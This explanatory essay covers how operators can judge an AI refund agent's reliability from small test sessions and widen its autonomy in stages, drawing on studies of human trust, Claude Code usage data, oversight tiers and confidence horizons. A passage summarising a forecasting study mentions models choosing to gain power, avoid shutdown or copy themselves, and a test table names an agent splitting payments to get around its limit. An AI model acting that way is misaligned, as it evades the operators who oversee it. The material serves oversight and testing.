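An operator who doesn't do the arithmetic will form an impression of the agent during the session and act on it. Psychologists have compared such impressions with Bayes' rule since the 1960s, mostly in experiments with cards and coins, and have found that people sometimes overrate evidence and sometimes underrate it. People tend to overrate evidence like a session of 20 runs with no failures.

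### Too much faith in small samples

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked 84 people at professional meetings of psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a further group of 10 would give a significant result on its own. The median answer was 85%, but a reasonable estimate is 48%. Even if the true effect is as large as the observed one, a group half the size will fall short of significance slightly more often than not.

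Under the law of large numbers, very large random samples closely resemble the population they come from. Tversky and Kahneman's respondents seemed to expect the same of small samples. An operator who has seen 20 clean runs is also relying on a small sample, and may be surprised that the uniform prior gives only a 51% chance that the next 20 will all be clean.

The same belief leads people to read too much into differences between samples. In another question, a student finds a strong effect in 40 animals, repeats the experiment on 20 more, and gets a weaker, non-significant result in the same direction. The second result supports the first, and chance easily accounts for the difference between them. Yet the most common advice, given by 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference.

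An agent can fail in the second session after a clean first one without having changed at all, though an operator may ask why it has become worse. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at least one failure in the second session was already 49% before that session began. The cause of the failure is still worth finding.

Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that their respondents were representative. Peer Community In, a service that reviews research plans, published a recommendation of a planned replication by Hong and Feldman (2023), which criticizes the original article for giving very few details of its method.

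### Too little revision

Other experiments found the opposite error. In a typical one, the experimenter shows people two containers with different mixtures of colored chips, secretly picks one, draws some chips from it, and asks how likely it is that the chips came from a particular container. People usually revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, an error psychologists call conservatism.

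In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as a single observation should. He thought this was mainly because people understand what each observation means but combine several of them badly.

If this applied to the refund agent, 20 clean runs would shift the operator's opinion only as much as 4 to 10 should. An operator who began with even odds between a 1% and a 10% failure rate would end up 59% to 72% confident that the rate is 1%, instead of 87%.

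Operators may well be less cautious than this. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found less conservatism when each observation carried less information. A clean run carries very little information, since it multiplies the odds between those two agents by only 1.1.

### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

Tversky and Dale Griffin explained both errors by distinguishing the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, and weight is how much of it there is or how credible its source is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is how warm the praise is, and weight is how credible the writer is.

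Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), argued that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence relative to its weight. If so, people should be overconfident when a small sample looks impressive and underconfident when a large sample shows only a moderate tendency. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that his experiments with Griffin found both patterns. He also uses the distinction to reconcile the earlier results, since Edwards had shown people large samples of moderate strength, while the 1971 questions concerned fairly strong effects in small samples.

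An experiment that Kahneman and Tversky had published in 1972 shows how little sample size can matter to people. In one deck, two thirds of the cards carry the letter a and one third the letter b. In the other deck the proportions are reversed. Somebody picks a deck at random and draws cards from it, and participants judge how likely it is to be the deck with more a's. Different groups saw different numbers of cards:

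| Cards drawn | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a, 2 b | 80% | 68% |
| 8 a, 4 b | 94% | 70% |
| 40 a, 20 b | 99.9999% | 70% |

An a is twice as likely from the first deck as from the second, and a b is half as likely, so each a beyond the number of b's doubles the odds in favor of the first deck. The correct answer depends on this surplus, which grows from 2 to 20. The participants seem to have responded to the proportion of a's, which is two thirds in every row.

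A session of 20 clean runs has the greatest possible strength as evidence, because its success rate is 100%, but very little weight, because the sample is small. With a uniform prior, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 13% on the failure rate. A record of 30 failures in 3,000 runs has a lower success rate, 99%, but gives an upper bound of about 1.4%. An operator who looks only at success rates would prefer the agent with the clean session, though the other agent's record is much better evidence of reliability.

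Meeting someone briefly has a similar effect on how people judge them. Tversky describes a study in which participants predicted choices in a series of prisoner's dilemmas, games where two players each decide whether to cooperate. Participants were clearly overconfident in their predictions about a person they had met only briefly and slightly underconfident in predictions about themselves.

People neglect sample size even when they are paid for accuracy. When Benjamin, Moore and Rabin asked paid participants how the proportion of heads would vary in samples of 10, 1,000 and a million coin flips, they gave the same answers for all three. Training may help somewhat. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker gave 100 people practice with samples of different sizes, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger ones. As a remedy, Tversky and Kahneman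 recommended doing the calculation.

### Trust after successes and failures

Researchers who study people working with robots usually measure trust with questionnaires. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) lists three findings from earlier studies: a person's trust depends strongly on their trust a moment earlier, the robot's failures usually affect it more than its successes, and it stabilizes as the person gains experience with the robot.

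Guo and Yang built these regularities into a model that uses the same beta distribution as the refund calculations. A person's trust at any moment is

α / (α + β)

Each success increases α and each failure increases β, by amounts that the model learns for that person. If both amounts were 1, trust would follow the rule of succession. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports a typical prediction error of 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a test on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The model predicts how much people trust a robot, which may differ from how much they should trust it.

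Much of people's stronger reaction to failures is correct. After 20 clean runs, another clean run raises the expected success rate under the uniform prior by 0.2 percentage points, while a failure lowers it by 4.2. Someone who has watched those 20 runs therefore overreacts to a failure only if their trust falls by more than 4.2 points.

Early failures also deserve a stronger reaction at the time. Under the uniform prior, a failure in the first run lowers the expected success rate from 50% to 33%. But by the end of the session, the order of successes and failures should no longer matter if the runs are exchangeable.

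The order in which operators see successes and failures may affect how much they trust the agent. Tversky and Kahneman list undue confidence in early trends, such as the data from the first few subjects, among the consequences of believing in the law of small numbers. An early failure can also have a lasting effect because an operator who gives up on the agent after a failure in run 2 never sees the runs that might have restored confidence. An operator who grows too confident after an easy start, however, will probably see more failures and can correct the mistake.

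### From one task to another

An operator also has to decide how much to trust an agent with one task after it succeeds at another. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh and colleagues (2018) studied how people make this judgment about robots. They defined trust as the belief that a robot is competent to complete a task, and found that how much trust transfers between tasks depends on how similar and how difficult the tasks seem, and on how well the robot performed.

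These are sensible things to consider, since the earlier estimate for irregular refunds also depended on how similar they were to routine ones. But that estimate depends on how similar the refunds are for the agent, and the operator can only judge how similar they seem to a person.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people revise their expectations of language models. They showed people a question and asked how likely a model was to answer it correctly. Then they showed how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests, including law, mathematics and logical puzzles.

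For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs for which they would. The model predicted that people would revise their estimate in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Revisions also depended on how difficult the questions were. A correct answer to an easy question about colors had little effect on people's confidence on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer to the easy question was more likely to change it.

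This would be a good way to judge a human, but it misled people about Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study. The model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also followed soccer players as they swapped positions in one problem but failed on an almost identical one. In both examples, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

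A more capable model can be worse in use if its successes lead people to trust it with tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do any mathematics, and give it single-variable problems that it will get wrong. Users of the first model would see no such success, so they would not make this mistake.

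To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's predicted confidence with the answers of eight models. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will answer correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each prediction scores

y × b + w × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

so it earns credit for confidence before a right answer and for doubt before a wrong one. The weight w stands for the cost of mistakes. A person for whom mistakes are that costly should use the model only if b is at least w / (1 + w). The researchers then rescaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1.

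GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, with w = 1 (a threshold of 50%), but the worst, 0.379, with w = 99 (a threshold of 99%). At the higher threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and each was based on only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence that larger models mislead people more. The low scores are more worrying than the ranking. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers, so people apparently gave every model roughly a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong.

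The study's models are several generations old, and its participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model, not an agent at work. Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalize differently as they learn what language models can do. In the 2026 studies of hidden coding defects and web research, participants could examine an agent's finished work but were still often confident in wrong results. Those studies did not measure how trust extends to new tasks.

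### What users of coding agents do

Evidence from actual use comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people supervise Claude Code. By default, the program asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve its actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. (A session here is an ordinary working session, not a supervised test.)

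Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as users moving, as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

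Some of the increase in automatic approval may be justified by what users have learned about the agent. If a user had checked 750 sessions and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.4%, compared with 5.7% after 50 sessions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3.

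Habit could produce the same increase. Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and doesn't expect people to act safely if they have to click "OK" every few steps. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, cites an approval rate of 93%. People might approve that often because the agent nearly always proposes sensible actions, or because they no longer read the requests. Someone who already approves everything without reading it could switch on automatic approval without trusting the agent any more than before.

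The increase could occur even if no one changed their behavior. Suppose 20% of new users always approve automatically and the rest never do. If 40% of the first group keep using the program for 750 sessions, but only 15% of the second group do, then 40% of the users who reach 750 sessions will be automatic approvers. Users who reach that point are unusual, because Anthropic's curve covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day.

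The increase in interruptions also has several possible explanations. Experienced users may have learned to recognize trouble, but Anthropic notes that they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who approve every action in advance also have less need to interrupt. Some interruptions had causes other than mistakes. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

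Supervision also seems to be lighter where mistakes are more likely. Anthropic's data from other companies' agents shows some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so the difference need not mean that people trust agents more with hard tasks. Anthropic also suspects that more of the complex tasks come from experienced users.

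Researchers could distinguish learning, habit and selection by following the same users over time. Users who were learning would use automatic approval more after good results, but only for the kinds of task that had gone well, and less after failures. Habit would increase automatic approval whatever the results. If selection were the only cause, no individual's use of it would change. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two per person, which is too few to show how most individuals' trust develops.

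## Designing a session and widening autonomy

An operator who wants to decide by calculation instead of habit needs two figures besides the posterior: what an unsupervised run saves and what a failure costs. Suppose that letting the refund agent work alone saves the shop 5 euros of staff time per run, and that a failure costs 80 euros that a supervisor would have prevented. If the agent fails with probability p, the average gain per run is

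5 − 80p

The shop breaks even at a failure probability of p = 5/80, or 6.25%. After 20 clean runs, the uniform prior gives a mean failure probability of 4.5%, so the shop can expect to gain about 1.36 euros per run by letting the agent work alone.

The mean is the right figure to compare with 6.25%, because the costs of many small failures add up. An operator who waited for the 95% upper bound to fall below 6.25% would need 46 clean runs and give up some savings in the meantime.

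If a failure costs 2,000 euros, the break-even probability drops to 0.25%. The table shows how many clean runs each of the four operators from the comparison of priors would need before the mean reaches each break-even point.

| Prior | Clean runs needed if a failure costs 80 euros | Clean runs needed if a failure costs 2,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 14 | 398 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 7 | 199 |
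| Beta(2, 18) | 12 | 780 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0 | 300 |

All four operators would approve the agent after 20 clean runs if a failure costs 80 euros, and none would if it costs 2,000. These figures assume that the operator notices every failure. If checks catch only half of the failures, the operator with a uniform prior would need 30 clean runs instead of 14.

The shop can also reduce the cost of a failure instead of testing for longer. If the payment system blocks refunds above 50 euros, a failure may cost 80 euros instead of 2,000, and 20 runs may be enough again.

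### Harm that nobody can undo

Average loss is a poor guide when a single failure could end the business. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 200,000 chance per run of publishing the whole customer database, and that this would cost 500,000 euros. The average loss is 2.50 euros per run, half of what the shop saves, so autonomy still saves money on average. But a shop that handles 100,000 refunds a year would have a 39% chance of such a leak within the year. If it went bankrupt, it would never collect the later savings meant to offset the loss. Customers would also bear much of the harm without sharing in the savings.

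The other problem is that nobody knows the 1 in 200,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who claims that a system fails with probability at most L and is confident in the claim with probability c. If the claim is wrong, the failure probability could be as high as H. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

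c × L + (1 − c) × H

In their example, the claim is one failure in a billion, the confidence is 99%, and H is 1 in 1,000. The result is about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming one failure in a trillion would barely lower it.

Failure-free operation lowers this bound slowly. An assessor who is 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 failure-free uses before the bound falls to 1 in 10,000.

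The operator can instead set a limit on the chance of any irreversible harm during the planned period of service. A limit of 1% over 100,000 runs requires a failure probability of about 1 in 10 million per run. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 30 million clean runs, so the operator has to remove the agent's opportunity to do the harm. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a statistical confidence bound can't replace a permission boundary for agents that modify themselves.

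Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone and notifies the operator when it takes medium-risk ones. It needs a person's approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. A refund agent could pay 30 euros alone but would need approval to delete a customer's account, however many runs it had completed without errors.

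### The value of one more run

Another supervised run is useful only if its result could change the decision. If each failure costs 80 euros, the shop would let the agent work alone after 20 clean runs. A clean 21st run wouldn't change that decision, but a failure would raise the mean estimate of the failure rate to 2/23, or 8.7%, and the shop would keep supervising.

At a failure rate of 8.7%, unsupervised work loses an average of 1.96 euros per run. If the agent is to handle another 1,000 refunds, learning about the problem would save the shop almost 2,000 euros. The 21st supervised run has a 1 in 22 chance of revealing the failure, so it is worth about 89 euros. It costs only the 1.36 euros that the shop would expect to gain by leaving the agent unsupervised for that run.

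After twenty clean runs, autonomy is a better choice than permanent supervision, but more testing is still worthwhile if the decision is final. Another supervised run is worth much less if someone audits the refunds every week and the shop can withdraw the agent's autonomy, because the shop would soon learn about failures anyway.

After 29 clean runs, a single failure would raise the mean only to 6.25% and would no longer change the decision. One more run by itself is therefore worth nothing, but ten more might be worth doing because there is about a 6% chance that at least two would fail, which would raise the mean to 7.3% or more.

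If failures cost 2,000 euros, one more clean run after the first 20 can't change the decision either. But the shop will go on supervising in that case, so it collects the remaining evidence at no extra cost if somebody keeps a complete log.

### Getting more out of 20 runs

The choice of requests can matter more than their number. Suppose the agent takes the customer's word for the purchase date and pays 60% of late claims with a false date. If such claims make up 1% of ordinary requests, 20 ordinary runs have an 11% chance of revealing the flaw, while four runs in which the operator submits late claims with false dates have a 97% chance.

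An operator with 20 runs might divide them like this:

| Runs | Request | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Drawn at random from last month's queue | A frequent ordinary mistake |
| 4 | Late claims with a false purchase date | The agent doesn't check the order record |
| 3 | Other customers' records are within reach | The agent looks at data it doesn't need |
| 3 | The payment tool times out | The agent pays twice |
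| 2 | The correct refund is just above the agent's limit | The agent splits the payment to get around the limit |

Varied requests also raise the effective sample size, and the last four rows can reveal failures that the first row might never give the agent a chance to make. But each row on its own supports only a weak conclusion. Even if the agent handles all four false dates correctly, its mean failure probability for such claims is still 1 in 6 under the uniform prior.

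The operator should write down what counts as a failure before the first run. Suppose the agent pays the right amount but tells the customer the money will arrive in three days, when it takes ten. The mean estimated failure rate is 9.1% if the operator counts this as a failure, which is too high for the agent to work alone, but an acceptable 4.5% if the operator lets it pass. An operator who has already seen the other 19 results and wants to finish the session will find it hard to judge that run fairly. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* lists checkpoints without pass criteria as a common mistake, because approvers without an objective standard make inconsistent decisions.

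The log should also include near misses, such as when the agent enters 400 euros for a 40-euro order and corrects it before paying. Near misses are more frequent than failures, so an operator can learn more about them from a short session. If the operator knew from other records that one such error in ten goes uncorrected, a session of 20 runs with three near misses and no failures would suggest a failure rate of about 18% × 10% = 1.8%. The same session without any near misses would suggest 0.45%, but a log that records only failures would show 20 clean runs in both cases.

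The "one in ten" figure is the weak point. Bishop and colleagues (2022) describe the link between such early indicators and actual accidents as the main open question about using the indicators for self-driving cars.

### Reweighting targeted tests

A session full of difficult requests makes an agent look worse than it would in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of the 20 test requests are irregular and the rest are routine, while only a tenth of real requests are irregular. The agent fails three times, always on irregular requests. Its failure rate in the test is 15%, but that doesn't estimate its failure rate on the shop's normal queue.

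To correct for the difference, the operator gives each run a weight:

share of that kind of request in ordinary use / its share in the test

An irregular run gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and a routine one 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. The three failures then count as 0.6 of a failure in 20 runs, or 3%. Three failures on routine requests would have counted as 5.4, or 27%.

The 3% is less reassuring than it looks because it treats the failure rate on routine requests as zero after only ten clean runs. With a separate uniform prior for each kind of request, the mean estimated failure rate is 8.3% for routine requests and 33% for irregular ones, which gives 10.8% for the normal queue. The operator learned more about irregular requests by spending half the session on them, but learned less about the routine requests that make up 90% of the work.

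The shop doesn't know how common some kinds of request are in ordinary use. For example, its records can't show how many customers lied about a date without anyone noticing. If customers give false dates in 0.5% to 5% of requests and the agent fails on 1 in 6 of those requests, these failures add between 0.08 and 0.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

Reweighting also needs test requests that resemble real ones within each kind. Bishop and colleagues require everything that could affect an accident to have the same distribution in observed and future use. A single test car can't meet this requirement because it can't sample all the regions where the later fleet will drive. A fleet's average safety may also differ from that of a specific vehicle, a distinction Popov (2026) draws in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Similarly, the copy of the shop's agent that handles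 insurance claims may need its own weights.

If a tester rewrites a request a thousand times until the agent breaks a rule, weighting the result can't turn it into a failure rate. It shows that the failure is possible, but real customers may never send anything like the final version.

### Forecasting rare behavior

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary requests, and the tester may not know how to provoke them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast them from a test with far fewer requests than the model will receive in use.

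The method measures how close each request comes to causing a failure. A model might give a harmful answer to one request once in 10,000 attempts and to another once in 20. A single attempt at each would probably look clean, so the researchers estimate each request's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one attempt produces the unwanted behavior. They then proceed in four steps:

1. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
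2. For the ten highest scores in the test, they note what share of the test requests scored at least that high.
3. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share as a function of the score.
4. They extend the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n requests.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst request. Suppose p is 0.1% for the worst request in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −log p has dropped by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it drops by a third each time, the worst request in 10,000 will cause the behavior in 4.6% of attempts, and the worst in 100,000 in 13%.

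Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how dangerous the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

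They also used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers as many as 500,000 requests once each. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. The chance could be high even when no single request was especially dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

Most of these tests used the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts for the worst request were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

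Another experiment used multiple-choice questions with 100,000 different sets of instructions to test whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid a shutdown, or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, but 14 in the cases that matter most, where the test had not yet produced the behavior. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

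The method assumes that the test and later use draw on the same mix of requests, so it fails if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it for something new. It also assumes that the test is large enough to reach the range where the line is straight. Because the forecast uses only the ten highest scores, a few unusual requests can change it a lot, and the method gives no margin of error. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of requests but could not check this.

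A session of 20 runs can't supply the data this method needs, because one clean attempt per request doesn't distinguish a p of 0 from a p of 5%. The shop would have to repeat perhaps 1,000 past requests 100 times each in simulation and check all 100,000 results. This may be feasible for wrong payments that a program can recognize. However, the experiments tested the straight line only on single answers, so the shop would also be assuming that it holds for agents that take many steps.

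### The confidence horizon

An operator can use a staged rollout, giving the agent a little more freedom each time it has done well. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes a typical sequence for automated workflows. The workflow first only reports, then shows the changes it would make, then makes them in a safe copy if necessary, and finally acts on the live system.

How large a step the evidence supports depends on the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which the probability of no failure stays above a chosen level. With the uniform prior, n clean runs and a required confidence c, the horizon is

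(n + 1) × (1 − c) / c

rounded down to a whole run. After 20 clean runs, it is 2 runs at 90% confidence, 5 at 80% and 21 at 50%. To be 90% confident that the next 200 runs are all clean, an overnight shift for forty copies, the operator would need 1,799 clean runs.

An operator can try to reach 1,799 clean runs in stages. The agent does 2 runs alone, someone checks them, and if they are clean, the horizon grows slightly. Each stage has at least a 90% chance of going well. But the horizon is only about a ninth of the runs so far, so reaching 1,799 takes more than 40 stages, and the chance that the agent passes them all is 21/1,800, or 1.2%. Staging limits how much the agent can do before somebody notices the first failure, though it doesn't make that failure much less likely. It works only if somebody checks each stage before the next one begins.

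### Prior confidence and a growing fleet

A horizon of 2 runs follows from a prior that gives no weight to the possibility that failures are extremely rare. Bishop and colleagues calculate the horizon for an assessor who does give it weight. In the simplest version of their model, the assessor states only a probability that the system can never fail, as in the earlier calculation for possibly perfect systems. The horizon is then a fixed multiple of the amount of clean operation so far.

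| Future operation to cover | Prior confidence needed for 90% | Prior confidence needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the system has completed | 67% | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% |

Clean operation therefore contributes most over short horizons and almost nothing over the longest.

One of their examples is a fleet of self-driving vehicles for a closed site such as a mine. The assessor is 92% confident that the vehicles have no dangerous design faults and wants to be 95% confident of no accidents, so the horizon is 5 times the past operation. If five vehicles drive for 24 months without an accident, they complete 120 vehicle-months. The horizon is then 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for five vehicles.

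The company then adds 10 vehicles a month. The 600 vehicle-months are still valid, but the larger fleet uses them up in about 10 months. If the company adds only 3 vehicles a month during the first year of expansion, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. It then grows again as long as there are no accidents, because the larger fleet also collects evidence faster.

The same effect applies to the refund agent. If each copy handles five requests a day, a horizon of 200 runs lasts 40 working days with one copy and one day with forty.

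For early tests of cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues instead assume an assessor who is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometers. Over a short enough period, this is practically the same as being 80% confident that there will be no accidents. If the required confidence is 90%, the horizon is 3 times the past operation. One car can drive in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The fleet has then driven for 13 vehicle-months, so its horizon is 39 vehicle-months, enough for the nine cars to drive for another 4.3 months.

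An operator with the same 80% confidence that severe failures are rarer than 1 in a million runs could go from 20 clean runs to 60 more, and then to 240. Under the uniform prior, the horizon was 2 runs. The difference comes entirely from the operator's 80% confidence, which the session can't provide.

Bishop and colleagues' model requires that the system and its use stay the same, or that the assessor show convincingly that any change did no harm. They doubt that cars with frequent software updates meet this condition for long. The model also covers only the period before the first accident. One accident destroys all the confidence the model provides, which they consider reasonable for a system that should have no accidents early on. Even a good car will eventually have an accident in later service, and the method then needs extending.

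### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving vehicle safety, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that building confidence from accident-free testing alone exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same objection to arguments that a system is "probably perfect" and to phased releases of software updates. An outline of the same talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), concludes that testing without a driver is unsafe even when it starts small.

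The arithmetic supports much of this. In the car example, there is no past operation to multiply before the first month, so the model guarantees only the original 80% for that month. The assessor's statement is therefore compatible with an almost 20% chance of an accident, a risk that pedestrians would bear without having agreed to it.

Bishop and colleagues would reply that nobody should start without good prior evidence, such as simulation and closed-track tests, and that their method shows how much risk each step involves. But the method relies on somebody's stated confidence as well as on exposure, and the 80% in their example is an assumption.

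Koopman proposes building instead on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bishop and colleagues describe related work by Koopman and others in which developers keep updating this argument with data from operation, including accidents and early signs of trouble.

For the refund agent, the safety case might include the claims that the payment system blocks everything above 50 euros, that the agent checks the order record before it pays, and that staff find wrong payments within a day. Suppose that in run 1,000 the agent tries to pay 400 euros, the limit fails to stop it, and the payment bounces only because the customer's card has expired. An operator who counts exposure would record this as another clean run. But it disproves one of the main claims in the safety case, so an operator who maintains one should withdraw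 the agent's autonomy until the limit works.

A shop can avoid part of the risk that worries Koopman by first running the agent on copies of the shop's records or having a person approve every payment. Neither safeguard is possible for a car on a road with pedestrians. Once the agent works alone, though, customers bear the risk of leaked data, just as pedestrians bear the risk from the car.

An operator can also combine the two approaches, using the safety case to justify the prior confidence and then the confidence horizon to limit the size of the next step.

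### A company guide and its thresholds

GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, publishes a guide to widening an agent's autonomy in stages. At first the agent suggests and a person acts. Then the agent acts with a person's approval, and finally it works alone within set limits while people handle the exceptions. Before each step, the operator should set an explicit threshold for the agent's success rate "over enough instances". If the agent has met the threshold but its autonomy has not widened, the operator should ask why at regular reviews.

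The guide doesn't specify a rate or a number of instances. GitLab gives numbers elsewhere, but for AI features in its products rather than for autonomous agents. Its *AI Evaluation Guidelines* give 85% accuracy as an example threshold, and its *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* recommend a test set of at least 100 prompts in some cases.

A refund agent that just met both figures, with 15 failures in 100 runs, would have a mean failure probability of 15.7%. If each failure cost 80 euros, the shop would lose about 7.50 euros per unsupervised run. To avoid a loss, the agent could fail at most 5 times in 100 runs. If each failure cost 2,000 euros, even 100 runs without a failure would be too few, and they would give a 90% confidence horizon of only 11 runs. An 85% threshold may be fine for a feature whose mistakes a user sees and ignores, but the shop has to base its threshold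 on the cost of a failure.

If promotion requires improvement instead of a fixed level, an agent can qualify by chance. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time. One condition is that people corrected it less often in the latest batch of work than three batches earlier. With batches of 20 and a constant 5% chance of correction, an agent that hasn't changed would meet this condition about a third of the time. The paper also proposes demoting an agent automatically when its correction rate rises above a set limit. A reviewer who has stopped checking carefully would not trigger the demotion, so the shop needs to add a few known errors to the queue and see whether the reviewer catches them.
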